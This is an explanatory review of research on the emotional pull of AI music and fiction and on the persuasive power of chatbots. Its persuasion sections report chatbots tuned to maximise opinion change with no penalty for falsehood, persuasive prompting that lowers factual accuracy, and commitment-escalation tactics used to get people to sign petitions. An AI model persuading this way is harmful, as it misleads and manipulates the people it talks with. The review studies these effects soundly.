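| True | Energising | 19 | 31 | 11 | 37 |
| False | Calming | 36 | 12 | 25 | 22 |
| False | Energising | 25 | 22 | 17 | 31 |

Across both moods and all three groups, listeners preferred the AI piece in 51.2 per cent of cases and the human piece in 43.1 per cent. But they judged the human piece more effective in 58.9 per cent of cases and the AI piece in 33.9 per cent. The human piece's advantage in effectiveness comes entirely from the energising pair, where it won by 110 votes to 34. The calming pair tied at 69 votes each.

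Listeners also rated how strongly they felt various emotions after each piece. These ratings mostly did not differ significantly between AI and human music. The exception was "energetic, lively", on which the human energising piece scored higher among listeners given true labels or no labels. The calming pieces produced similar ratings for "relaxed, peaceful". These results broadly agree with listeners' judgements that the producer's energising piece worked better than Suno's and that neither calming piece had a clear advantage.

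MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* goes further and presents the study as evidence that human-composed music is better at producing the intended emotions. The experiment used only one AI piece and one human piece for each mood, which is too few to support such a general conclusion. Suno may have produced a dull energising track on its first attempt. Myndstream, which employs Ray Chaudhuri, had an interest in the outcome, and it supported the research with a gift, wrote the briefs and supplied the human music. However, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and one of them, that people would prefer the human music when it was unlabelled, failed for the calming pair.

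The labels affected which piece people preferred more than which they thought effective. With true labels, 41 per cent preferred the calming AI piece, compared with 72 per cent when it was labelled "human" and 69 per cent when it had no label. People who saw no labels usually mistook the calming AI piece for the human one, and 32 of the 34 who preferred it thought a person had composed it. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri suggest that these listeners may have liked it because they thought it was human. The listeners could equally have liked it first and then assumed that the better piece was the human one.

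Of the listeners who preferred a human piece, 89 per cent also found it more effective, compared with only 54.8 per cent of those who preferred an AI piece. This gap between preference and effectiveness matters because developers already use listeners' ratings in preference training for music generators. Music optimised for liking may be very agreeable without being especially good at calming or energising anyone.

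### Other studies and newer generators

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how listeners respond to AI music, some of which varied only who listeners were told had composed it. When researchers compared actual AI and human recordings, listeners often rated the human music higher on emotional intensity or style, or preferred it overall. In one study, 101 people could hardly tell AI-generated Japanese pop from the human kind, but they judged the human songs more emotionally intense. Thirty-two fans of progressive metal also generally preferred human music, although some AI excerpts came close. Among these direct comparisons, only Fišer's found AI music more arousing. The review mistakenly lists that study as an experiment in which every participant heard all three kinds of soundtrack.

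He and Sun did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies measured too many different things. They also warn that AI and human recordings usually differ in production quality and familiarity, so a lower score for AI music may reflect poor mixing. Most studies played people short excerpts once, whereas a favourite song may gain its emotional force over years of listening.

In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, one of the studies in the review, Qi, Song and Yu (2026) tested which emotions Suno's music could convey. They had 283 students without musical training listen to 16 human pieces and 16 from Suno, and choose the emotion each expressed from a list of eight. The students recognised rage, ecstasy and terror more often in the human music, by 25.4, 21.5 and 17.0 percentage points respectively. The gap for grief was only 4.2 points, which could easily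 be due to chance. This resembles the MIT result, in which Suno did worse with energetic music but about as well with calm music. However, Qi and colleagues measured only whether listeners recognised an emotion, and a listener can recognise rage in a piece without feeling it.

Suno seems to have become more appealing since the MIT experiment, which dates from September 2024. *YuE2* (2026), a technical paper on another music generator, reports tests in which experts compared that system's songs with those from several versions of Suno. When the developers selected the best of eight attempts, the experts preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5, were almost evenly divided between it and v5, and preferred v6 to it. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test in which 50 music professionals preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5 in 55.4 per cent of comparisons, but to v5.5 in only 50.3 per cent.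 Neither paper's tests included human music, so they can't show whether the latest generators have overtaken human composers.

### Music adjusted to the listener's body

Some researchers have built systems that directly target a bodily response. *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety* describes one that 40 anxious students used while wearing wristbands that recorded their heart rate and skin response. Every 30 seconds, the system checked these signals for rising arousal. If it found any, it slowed the music and simplified the melody. This system optimises for calm, which is what the listener wants, but a similar one could be designed to raise excitement.

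There is still little evidence that such feedback works. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, a critical review, found only one study that measured the body's automatic responses. After 20 minutes of adaptive music, participants' skin conductance had fallen and a heart-rate measure associated with relaxation had risen. But the study had no comparison group, so the improvement might have come from resting, hearing any music or expecting to feel better. *The application of AI-assisted music therapy tools in mental health interventions* cites evidence that, without feedback, computer-composed and human-composed relaxation music have similar effects on the body and on reported feelings.

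### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Figures from the French streaming service Deezer give little sign that people listen to a lot of AI music, as we would expect if it had an unusually strong appeal. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all new uploads. Yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. Without the fraudulent streams, AI music could account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of the total.

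Fraud also explains much of the uploading. Someone who earns money from automated plays needs a large number of tracks, but nobody has to enjoy them. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had concluded that much of the uploaded AI music was essentially spam, after considering whether it belonged to a new genre or reflected the tastes of younger listeners. The number of uploads is therefore a poor guide to how well AI music can move people when it is made to.

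The low share of streams is also a poor test of the music's appeal. Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and gives this as the reason for the low share in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Comparing shares of uploads and streams might also make new human tracks look unpopular, because uploads are new deliveries while people stream music from many decades. Deezer puts its detector's accuracy at 99.8 per cent, but its researchers have acknowledged that the tool recognises only the output of certain generators, so some AI songs may be counted as human.

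AI music has reached many listeners on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey across eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. Many people evidently find some AI tracks good enough to keep, probably often without knowing that they are AI-generated. However, the 57 per cent figure includes people with only one such track, and it does not measure how often they played it.

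## AI-written poems and short stories

Readers have to understand a poem or story before it can move them, so writing takes more effort from its audience than a picture or a tune does. AI-generated writing may therefore have an advantage because it's easy to follow, even without exaggeration.

### ChatGPT's imitations of ten poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiment on AI poetry in 2024. They chose five fairly short and little-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Walt Whitman, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5, which is long outdated, for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

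In one test, participants read five poems by a named poet and five AI imitations, and tried to tell them apart. They did slightly worse than chance, and judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones. In a second test, participants rated ten poems on 14 scales, such as "beautiful", "original", "moving" and "mood or emotion". According to eWeek, they tended to rate the AI poems higher for qualities including rhythm and beauty.

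Porter and Machery think that people preferred the AI poems partly because those poems were more straightforward. When participants in the first test explained their guesses, they complained more often that a human poem "doesn't make sense" than that an AI poem didn't. Few of them knew much about poetry, and 90.4 per cent read it a few times a year at most. However, the more experienced readers were no better at telling the AI poems from the human ones.

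Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but disputes that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. He excluded one AI poem that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* and found that 42 of the other 49 consisted of four-line stanzas, mostly in strict metre with simple rhymes. A rule based only on stanza and rhyme sorts about 88 per cent of the poems correctly. The participants could probably have done as well if they had first seen a few labelled examples. They seem to have taken regular, readable verse for human work because they had the wrong idea of what AI poetry looks like.

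Davis also points out that most of the chosen poets did not write for a mass audience. Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling might have done better against ChatGPT than Eliot did. The experiment is good evidence that casual readers prefer easy poems to difficult ones, but it can't show whether they would prefer an easy AI poem to an equally easy human one.

### Kitsch and hedonic fluency

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) offer a broader explanation in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, systematically produce kitsch. Munich painters and art dealers used this word around 1870 for cheap artistic goods.

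Their account of kitsch comes mainly from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. In his view, kitsch depicts something that reliably arouses a stock emotion, one that most people share and feel without reflection, such as tenderness at the sight of children playing. Its form is competent but conventional, so the audience recognises the subject at once, and it adds little to what people already think or feel about it. Much of the emotion that kitsch arouses comes from the audience's own memories. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds its owner of a happy trip to Paris but means nothing to someone with no connection to the city.

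People might like such things because they are easy to process. In 2004, Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed the theory of hedonic fluency, which holds that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer familiar symbols, typical examples of a category and clear outlines. The AI faces that people found average, familiar and attractive fit this pattern.

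A story that is kitsch in this sense succeeds largely by leaving out whatever would slow the reader down. It does not depend on exaggeration, unlike the gull chick's painted rod.

### Ten prize-winning stories and their AI counterparts

To test whether readers notice kitsch in AI fiction, Klinge and colleagues chose ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, each about 500 words long, to cover a range of kitschiness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise each story's premise in fewer than 20 words, then write a new story from that premise alone.

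One of the originals is about a drunk man on a park bench. It describes, in fragments, how he screamed a child's name in a playground while other parents hurried their children away. GPT-4o's version is about a father named Sam, who clutches his dead daughter's toy lion. His memory of the accident is "a raw, jagged knife twisting deeper with every breath", and at the end he decides to honour her by changing his life.

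In a pilot study, 60 people chose the kitschier story in each pair without knowing who had written either. They chose the AI story in 50.7 per cent of votes, but this even split hid a disagreement about what "kitsch" means, as some people used the word for sentimental stories and others for badly written ones. For the main study, the team therefore asked 101 new readers to first choose one of four definitions. Each reader then compared five pairs, which gave 505 votes on which story was kitschier and 505 on which was more enjoyable.

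Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67 per cent of votes (plausible range 63 to 71 per cent). Their judgements of kitsch depended heavily on the definition:

| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Found the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, when they found it kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, when they found the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
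| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

The first two definitions match the academic idea of kitsch. The 52 readers who chose them rated the AI story kitschier in about 80 per cent of their votes, while the other 49 usually rated the human story kitschier. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o writes kitsch only under the academic definition. Because readers chose their own definitions, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from the kind of person who chose it. Assigning the definitions at random would have separated these two effects.

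Klinge and colleagues suggest that readers may have liked the AI stories because they were kitschy. They note that readers who defined kitsch as easy reading enjoyed the AI story much more often when they also found it kitschier. But judging by the published percentages, these readers found the human story kitschier in only 25 votes. Among readers who defined kitsch as "emotionally charged", the number was 26, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between 50.0 and 63.8 per cent. The paper nevertheless reports all these results as highly significant. The largest difference, among those who defined kitsch as "bad art", is almost self-evident, since people seldom enjoy the story they consider worse.

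The finding that readers enjoyed the AI stories more is firmer. A jury had already picked the human stories as winners, so the comparison was more demanding than in some of the experiments on pictures. But a jury may value originality more than ordinary readers do, and the AI stories may have been slightly easier to get through because the prompt limited them to 450 words.

Under the definition of emotionally charged kitsch, such a story can seem to press the reader's buttons. Readers who thought the AI story fit this definition still enjoyed it more in nearly two-thirds of cases, so noticing the technique did not spoil the story for most of them. This technique hardly makes the story manipulative, any more than it does a horror film.

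### Whether training produces kitsch

According to Klinge and colleagues, kitsch is an almost unavoidable result of how companies train these models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which rewards common phrases. It may also reward common emotions, since broad feelings such as love and grief appear in more texts than any particular complicated feeling. Preference training then steers the model towards answers that people rate highly, and so towards mass appeal.

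Their experiment can't test this argument because it used only one model, and only in its finished form. A proper test would compare the same model before and after preference training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, came close to this with Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared the base model, trained only to predict the next word, with two versions also trained to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer.

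Each version wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. In each of 720 comparisons, people recruited online chose the more original of two poems, the more pleasant, or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Its most original poem about coffee described neurotransmitters going insane, while a further-trained version called coffee "a soothing friend". People liked a base model poem best on one topic and a poem from a further-trained version best on the other three. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

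These results support only part of the kitsch argument. Next-word prediction on its own did not produce the most pleasant poems, and the base model was the least conventional of the three. The later training seems to matter more. But there were only 60 poems, all very short, and the poetry experiment did not separate the effects of preference training from those of training to follow instructions.

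Other research suggests that preference training is the main cause of this sameness. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which a model's answers stayed varied after it had learned from examples, but became more alike after preference training. The same paper gives the example of particular models reusing names such as Elara or Elias. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that answers narrow partly because the people who rate them tend to prefer familiar text. If so, even a perfect training method would reproduce the raters' taste. Hedonic fluency would then affect AI writing twice, first when raters reward easy text and again when readers enjoy the result.

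AI fiction does exaggerate the physical signs of emotion. *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI stories, found that AI stories spell out their themes more, leave fewer loose ends, and more often describe emotion through the body. Where a human author might simply write that a character felt afraid, an AI story is more likely to mention a tight chest and cold sweat. These descriptions are the nearest thing in AI fiction to the stripes on the painted rod, but they don't necessarily produce the same physical reactions in the reader.

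### General readers and trained writers

Ease of reading should matter less to people who read for a living. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this by having two groups judge the same passages. The researchers recruited 28 writers (nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing) to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers.

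The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 of the authors, which means that they trained it further on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which correspond to these approximate shares of choices for the AI passage:

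| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, the trained writers strongly preferred the quality of the human passages, while general readers moderately preferred that of the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages.

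In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave. They appear to have used the same passages and trained writers, but a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easier to follow. They called passages "moving" or "powerful" but seldom explained why. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' motives.

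These reasons fit hedonic fluency well, but the fine-tuning result does not. Fine-tuning taught the model to write like a particular author and removed many of the usual signs of AI prose. A detection program flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. General readers' preference for AI grew from 57 to 70 per cent with fine-tuning, though it should have weakened if they had mainly wanted generic, conventional prose. The two preference figures are not strictly comparable, because the fine-tuned test covered fewer authors and only one model, but they suggest that people can also enjoy AI writing for its distinctive style.

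Trained writers can also favor text because it is easy to read. After learning that they had preferred some AI passages, one told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

General readers also agreed very little about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. A passage with an unusually strong appeal should have won over most readers. Instead, these results show a modest average preference among people with very different tastes.

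The human writers were imitating famous authors for $75 a passage, and their best original work might have done better. The contest left out the famous authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five older sets of ratings and found a much wider gap between general readers and experts. Business students preferred a small language model's film synopses to those of average writers in 57.6 per cent of comparisons. In another set, experts preferred stories by GPT and Claude models to stories from *The New Yorker* in only 2.2 per cent. Differences in the writing could explain much of this gap. The results of Chakrabarty and colleagues are better evidence about the readers themselves, because both groups judged the same pairs.

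In the analysis by Marco and colleagues, the human stories that experts preferred tended to be less positive on average than the AI stories, and they varied more in feeling. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), experts were also more likely to prefer a passage that an AI model had scored as more novel. For expert readers, a story that aims steadily at one familiar emotion may have less effect than one that keeps changing.

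In the largest test, a 2026 quiz in *The New York Times*, more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passage 54 per cent of the time, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The quiz was not a controlled experiment. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI model Claude had chosen the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that the short, isolated passages did not have to stay coherent at length, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

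### Liking, feeling and rereading

Most of these experiments asked which text people enjoyed or thought better written, which doesn't measure how strongly they felt. Porter and Machery came closest to measuring this with their scales for "moving" and "mood or emotion", on which the AI poems did well. But people may call a poem moving because they recognise the emotion it is meant to evoke, not because they feel it. Readers who like a poem may also rate it generously on every scale, and Porter and Machery say the AI poems had an advantage on all of them.

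Hedonic fluency predicts only that readers will like a text, not that they will cry or that their pulse will race. The theory of kitsch suggests that much of the emotion comes from what the subject already means to the reader. If so, a parent who has lost a child might find both versions of the story about the grieving father painful, whichever is better written. Researchers could test this by asking readers how sad they felt after each story and recording their skin conductance as they read. They would also need human and AI texts that are equally easy to understand, to find out whether any advantage remains.

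A single reading probably favours the easier text. Porter and Machery suggest that difficult poems reward study in a way that AI poems may not. Hedonic fluency also implies that rereading helps difficult poems more, because they become easier with each reading, while simple poems have less room to do so. If fluency explains the preference for AI poems, that preference should weaken when people read the same pair again a week later. If it doesn't, something else about the AI poems must appeal to readers.

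Repetition might also reduce the appeal of AI fiction as people read more of it. One neatly resolved story about grief can be satisfying, but readers may grow bored when story after story has a similar ending and another character named Elara. The votes Klinge and colleagues collected could provide an early hint, because each reader saw five pairs in random order. A fall in enjoyment of the AI stories between the first pair and the fifth would suggest that the appeal wears off, although a test with whole books would be far more informative.

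## Persuasion by AI text and conversation

Persuasion is easier to measure than emotion, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they read a message. In early experiments, AI-generated messages persuaded people about as well as human-written ones. In recent experiments, chatbots have been more persuasive than even expert humans, which raises the question of whether they persuade by arousing stronger feelings or in some other way.

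### Early comparisons

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. They searched for papers up to May 2025, found 112, and kept the seven that had a suitable design and reported enough data. These seven had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons, most of them about politics or health.

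The average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of AI, with a plausible range from −0.048 to 0.093. A randomly chosen person who had faced an AI would be more persuaded than one who had faced a human about 51 per cent of the time. But about 76 per cent of the variation in results seems to reflect real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so AI may have done better in some settings and worse in others.

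Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible reasons: the language model, the topic, and whether the persuader sent a single message or held a conversation. None made a clear difference on its own. When they put all three into one statistical model, AI did better in conversations than in single messages (by 0.49), better on health than on politics (by 0.22), and better with GPT-4 models than with Claude models (by 0.24). However, they estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that the combined model may have fitted chance patterns in the data. Their estimates also imply that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, its much stronger successor, which is hard to believe.

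Two of the 12 comparisons come from Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In late 2022 they had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write short messages in favour of a ban on smoking in public places or a ban on assault weapons. Ordinary people also wrote messages, and in the smoking experiment the most persuasive writer won $100. Compared with a message on an unrelated topic, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.36. For the weapons ban, the figures were 1.81 and 2.35. In both cases, chance could explain the difference between the AI and human messages.

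Newer experiments use stronger models, but the change from messages to conversations probably matters too. Bai and colleagues asked AI and human writers for messages of the same length, whereas in a live chat an AI can write several hundred words while a person is still composing a sentence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 per cent more. People can also hold conversations, so the format gives AI an advantage over them only if AI uses it better.

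### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI does make better use of it comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. With support from the UK government's AI Security Institute, they ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to argue using facts and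 evidence.

The researchers tried hard to find people more persuasive than the AI models. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

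| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
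| Professional canvassers | 19 | Proposals 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The 4.1 in the table is the gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment. Measured that way, the gap before coaching was 6.0. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was. The most persuasive person scored 9.9 points, while the AI average was 13.9.

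### Limiting how much the AI could write

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6), even though people's conversations with this version lasted as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI.

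The team's explanation is claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

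Participants' ratings of their conversation partner support the same conclusion. With the restricted AI, ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned both fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6.8 and 6.4 points. If the AI had been persuading people mainly through warmth, we would expect these last two ratings to have fallen more than the first two.

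This is good evidence that the quantity of text matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because the restriction changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims all at once. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but the researchers acknowledge that a long reply that arrives instantly may also leave readers less time to think of objections. A better experiment would vary only the number of claims and hold length and delay constant.

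The human persuaders also had some handicaps. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they had to persuade strangers in writing. A doorstep canvasser or a friend might do better.

### Training, instructions and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* helps explain what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They then used AI to count and assess 466,769 claims from the conversations, and checked its results against those of professional fact-checkers.

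The table shows how each change affected opinions (in points out of 100) and the share of the chatbot's claims that were accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 | Higher, when later training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | 12.5 points lower |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points lower |
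| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, possibly chance | 4.9 points higher |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 16 points lower for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not compared |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ in their post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the cause of the difference is unknown. For their own method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score, with no penalty for falsehood. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It did much less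 for leading commercial models (+0.63 on average), possibly because their replies varied too little for the selection to make much difference.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave chatbots the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and political views, but no method added more than a point. But these details reveal little about what a person fears or loves, and a chatbot that had talked with someone for months would have much more information to use.

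Overall, 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But whatever made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to increase the number of claims and reduce their accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10 claims, and 78 per cent were accurate.

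False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of prompting a model to give a lot of evidence.

### Emotional appeals compared with factual ones

In the expert study, every AI persuader on the policy questions was told to use facts, so it can't show how an emotional chatbot would have done. The earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judging and inviting the other person to talk about their experiences). The factual strategy changed opinions most, by 10.60 points. Moral reframing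 and deep canvassing changed them less than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which changed them by 8.34 points. None of these strategies is simply an emotional appeal, though, and a chatbot may be a poor deep canvasser because it has no experiences of its own to share.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the second of its two experiments, 9,950 British adults chatted with an AI. For most of them, the AI argued for a real petition on a topic such as child poverty or the treatment of pigs. It was instructed to use one of eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people. One strategy was to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice. Another was to provide facts and expert findings. The rest included helping people plan when and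 how they would sign, and drawing them into gradually larger commitments.

The factual strategy increased support for the petition the most, so the emotional one did no better at changing opinions. The factual strategy was the least effective at getting people to sign, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. Planning raised it by 21.2 points, gradual commitment by 20.6, and a combination of all the strategies by 23.7. The emotional strategy's effect was between those of the factual strategy and gradual commitment, so it beat the factual strategy by at most 4.4 points. Participants' own ratings suggest that the strategies broadly produced the states of mind the researchers intended, so the emotional chatbot probably did arouse some emotion, but it wasn't much more effective than the others.

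Human persuaders in the expert study showed no benefit from a less factual approach either. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach and may have picked whatever suited them or the person they were talking to.

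Bai and colleagues did not compare emotional messages with unemotional ones, although *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that emotional messages persuade less than logical ones. Readers in their study considered the writer of an AI message more logical, better informed, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the writer of a human message. The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive, so a calmer tone at least did not put the AI at a disadvantage.

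Marusich and colleagues tested persuasive language in their own experiment, which asked 320 people to predict, with help from GPT-4o, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The style of explanation made no clear difference to how often people were right, but explanations made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

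The calm style also appears outside persuasion experiments. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that language models rely mainly on logic and evidence, whereas people rely more on emotion, social pressure and the experiences of others. Compliments were the only technique both used about equally often.

Some evidence suggests that a friendly manner helps. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They had three older language models write replies and compared these with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often by starting with "I understand your perspective". Paid raters thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 per cent of cases.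 But only the human comments had actually done so, and few of them expressed trust. The raters may have been judging which reply was more pleasant to read.

### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

Even if emotional language does little to change opinions, it might stop people from noticing a bad argument. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with 200 short arguments that each contained a logical fallacy, such as attacking a person instead of their position or treating a belief as true because it is popular. Four language models rewrote these into 800 versions meant to arouse an emotion such as fear, sadness or enjoyment, by adding a story or vivid image or by using loaded words. Three people read each argument, named the fallacy if they found one, reported the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was.

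Readers saw some kind of fallacy in about 91 per cent of the originals and 86 per cent of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the emotional versions, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.56 for the originals on a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fallacies and wrong answers. Extra length doesn't seem to be the reason for the drop, because readers tended to do better on the versions that added more words.

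The emotional versions were hardly more convincing, scoring 0.04 standard deviations higher. Most arguments in the experiment were too weak for emotion to help much, and 59 per cent of ratings were the lowest possible. People might respond differently to emotion in an argument that was already nearly convincing.

The experiment also can't show that emotion caused the drop in detection, because it had no unemotional rewrites for comparison, and any rewording by an AI might blur an argument's structure. In an earlier check of eight models, about 11 per cent of rewrites failed to preserve the original fallacy. Chen and colleagues then chose four models that did well on that check, but if some of those models' rewrites also changed the fallacy, a reader who spotted the new one would have been marked wrong.

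Readers often did not feel the intended emotion either. They reported no emotion in nearly half of all cases. When they reported fear or sadness, they were worse at naming fallacies (0.28 and 0.34) than when they reported no emotion (0.44), and they found the arguments more convincing. They also found the arguments more convincing when they reported enjoyment, but they were then best at naming fallacies (0.53). Fear may make readers reason less carefully, but missing a fallacy may also make an argument more frightening.

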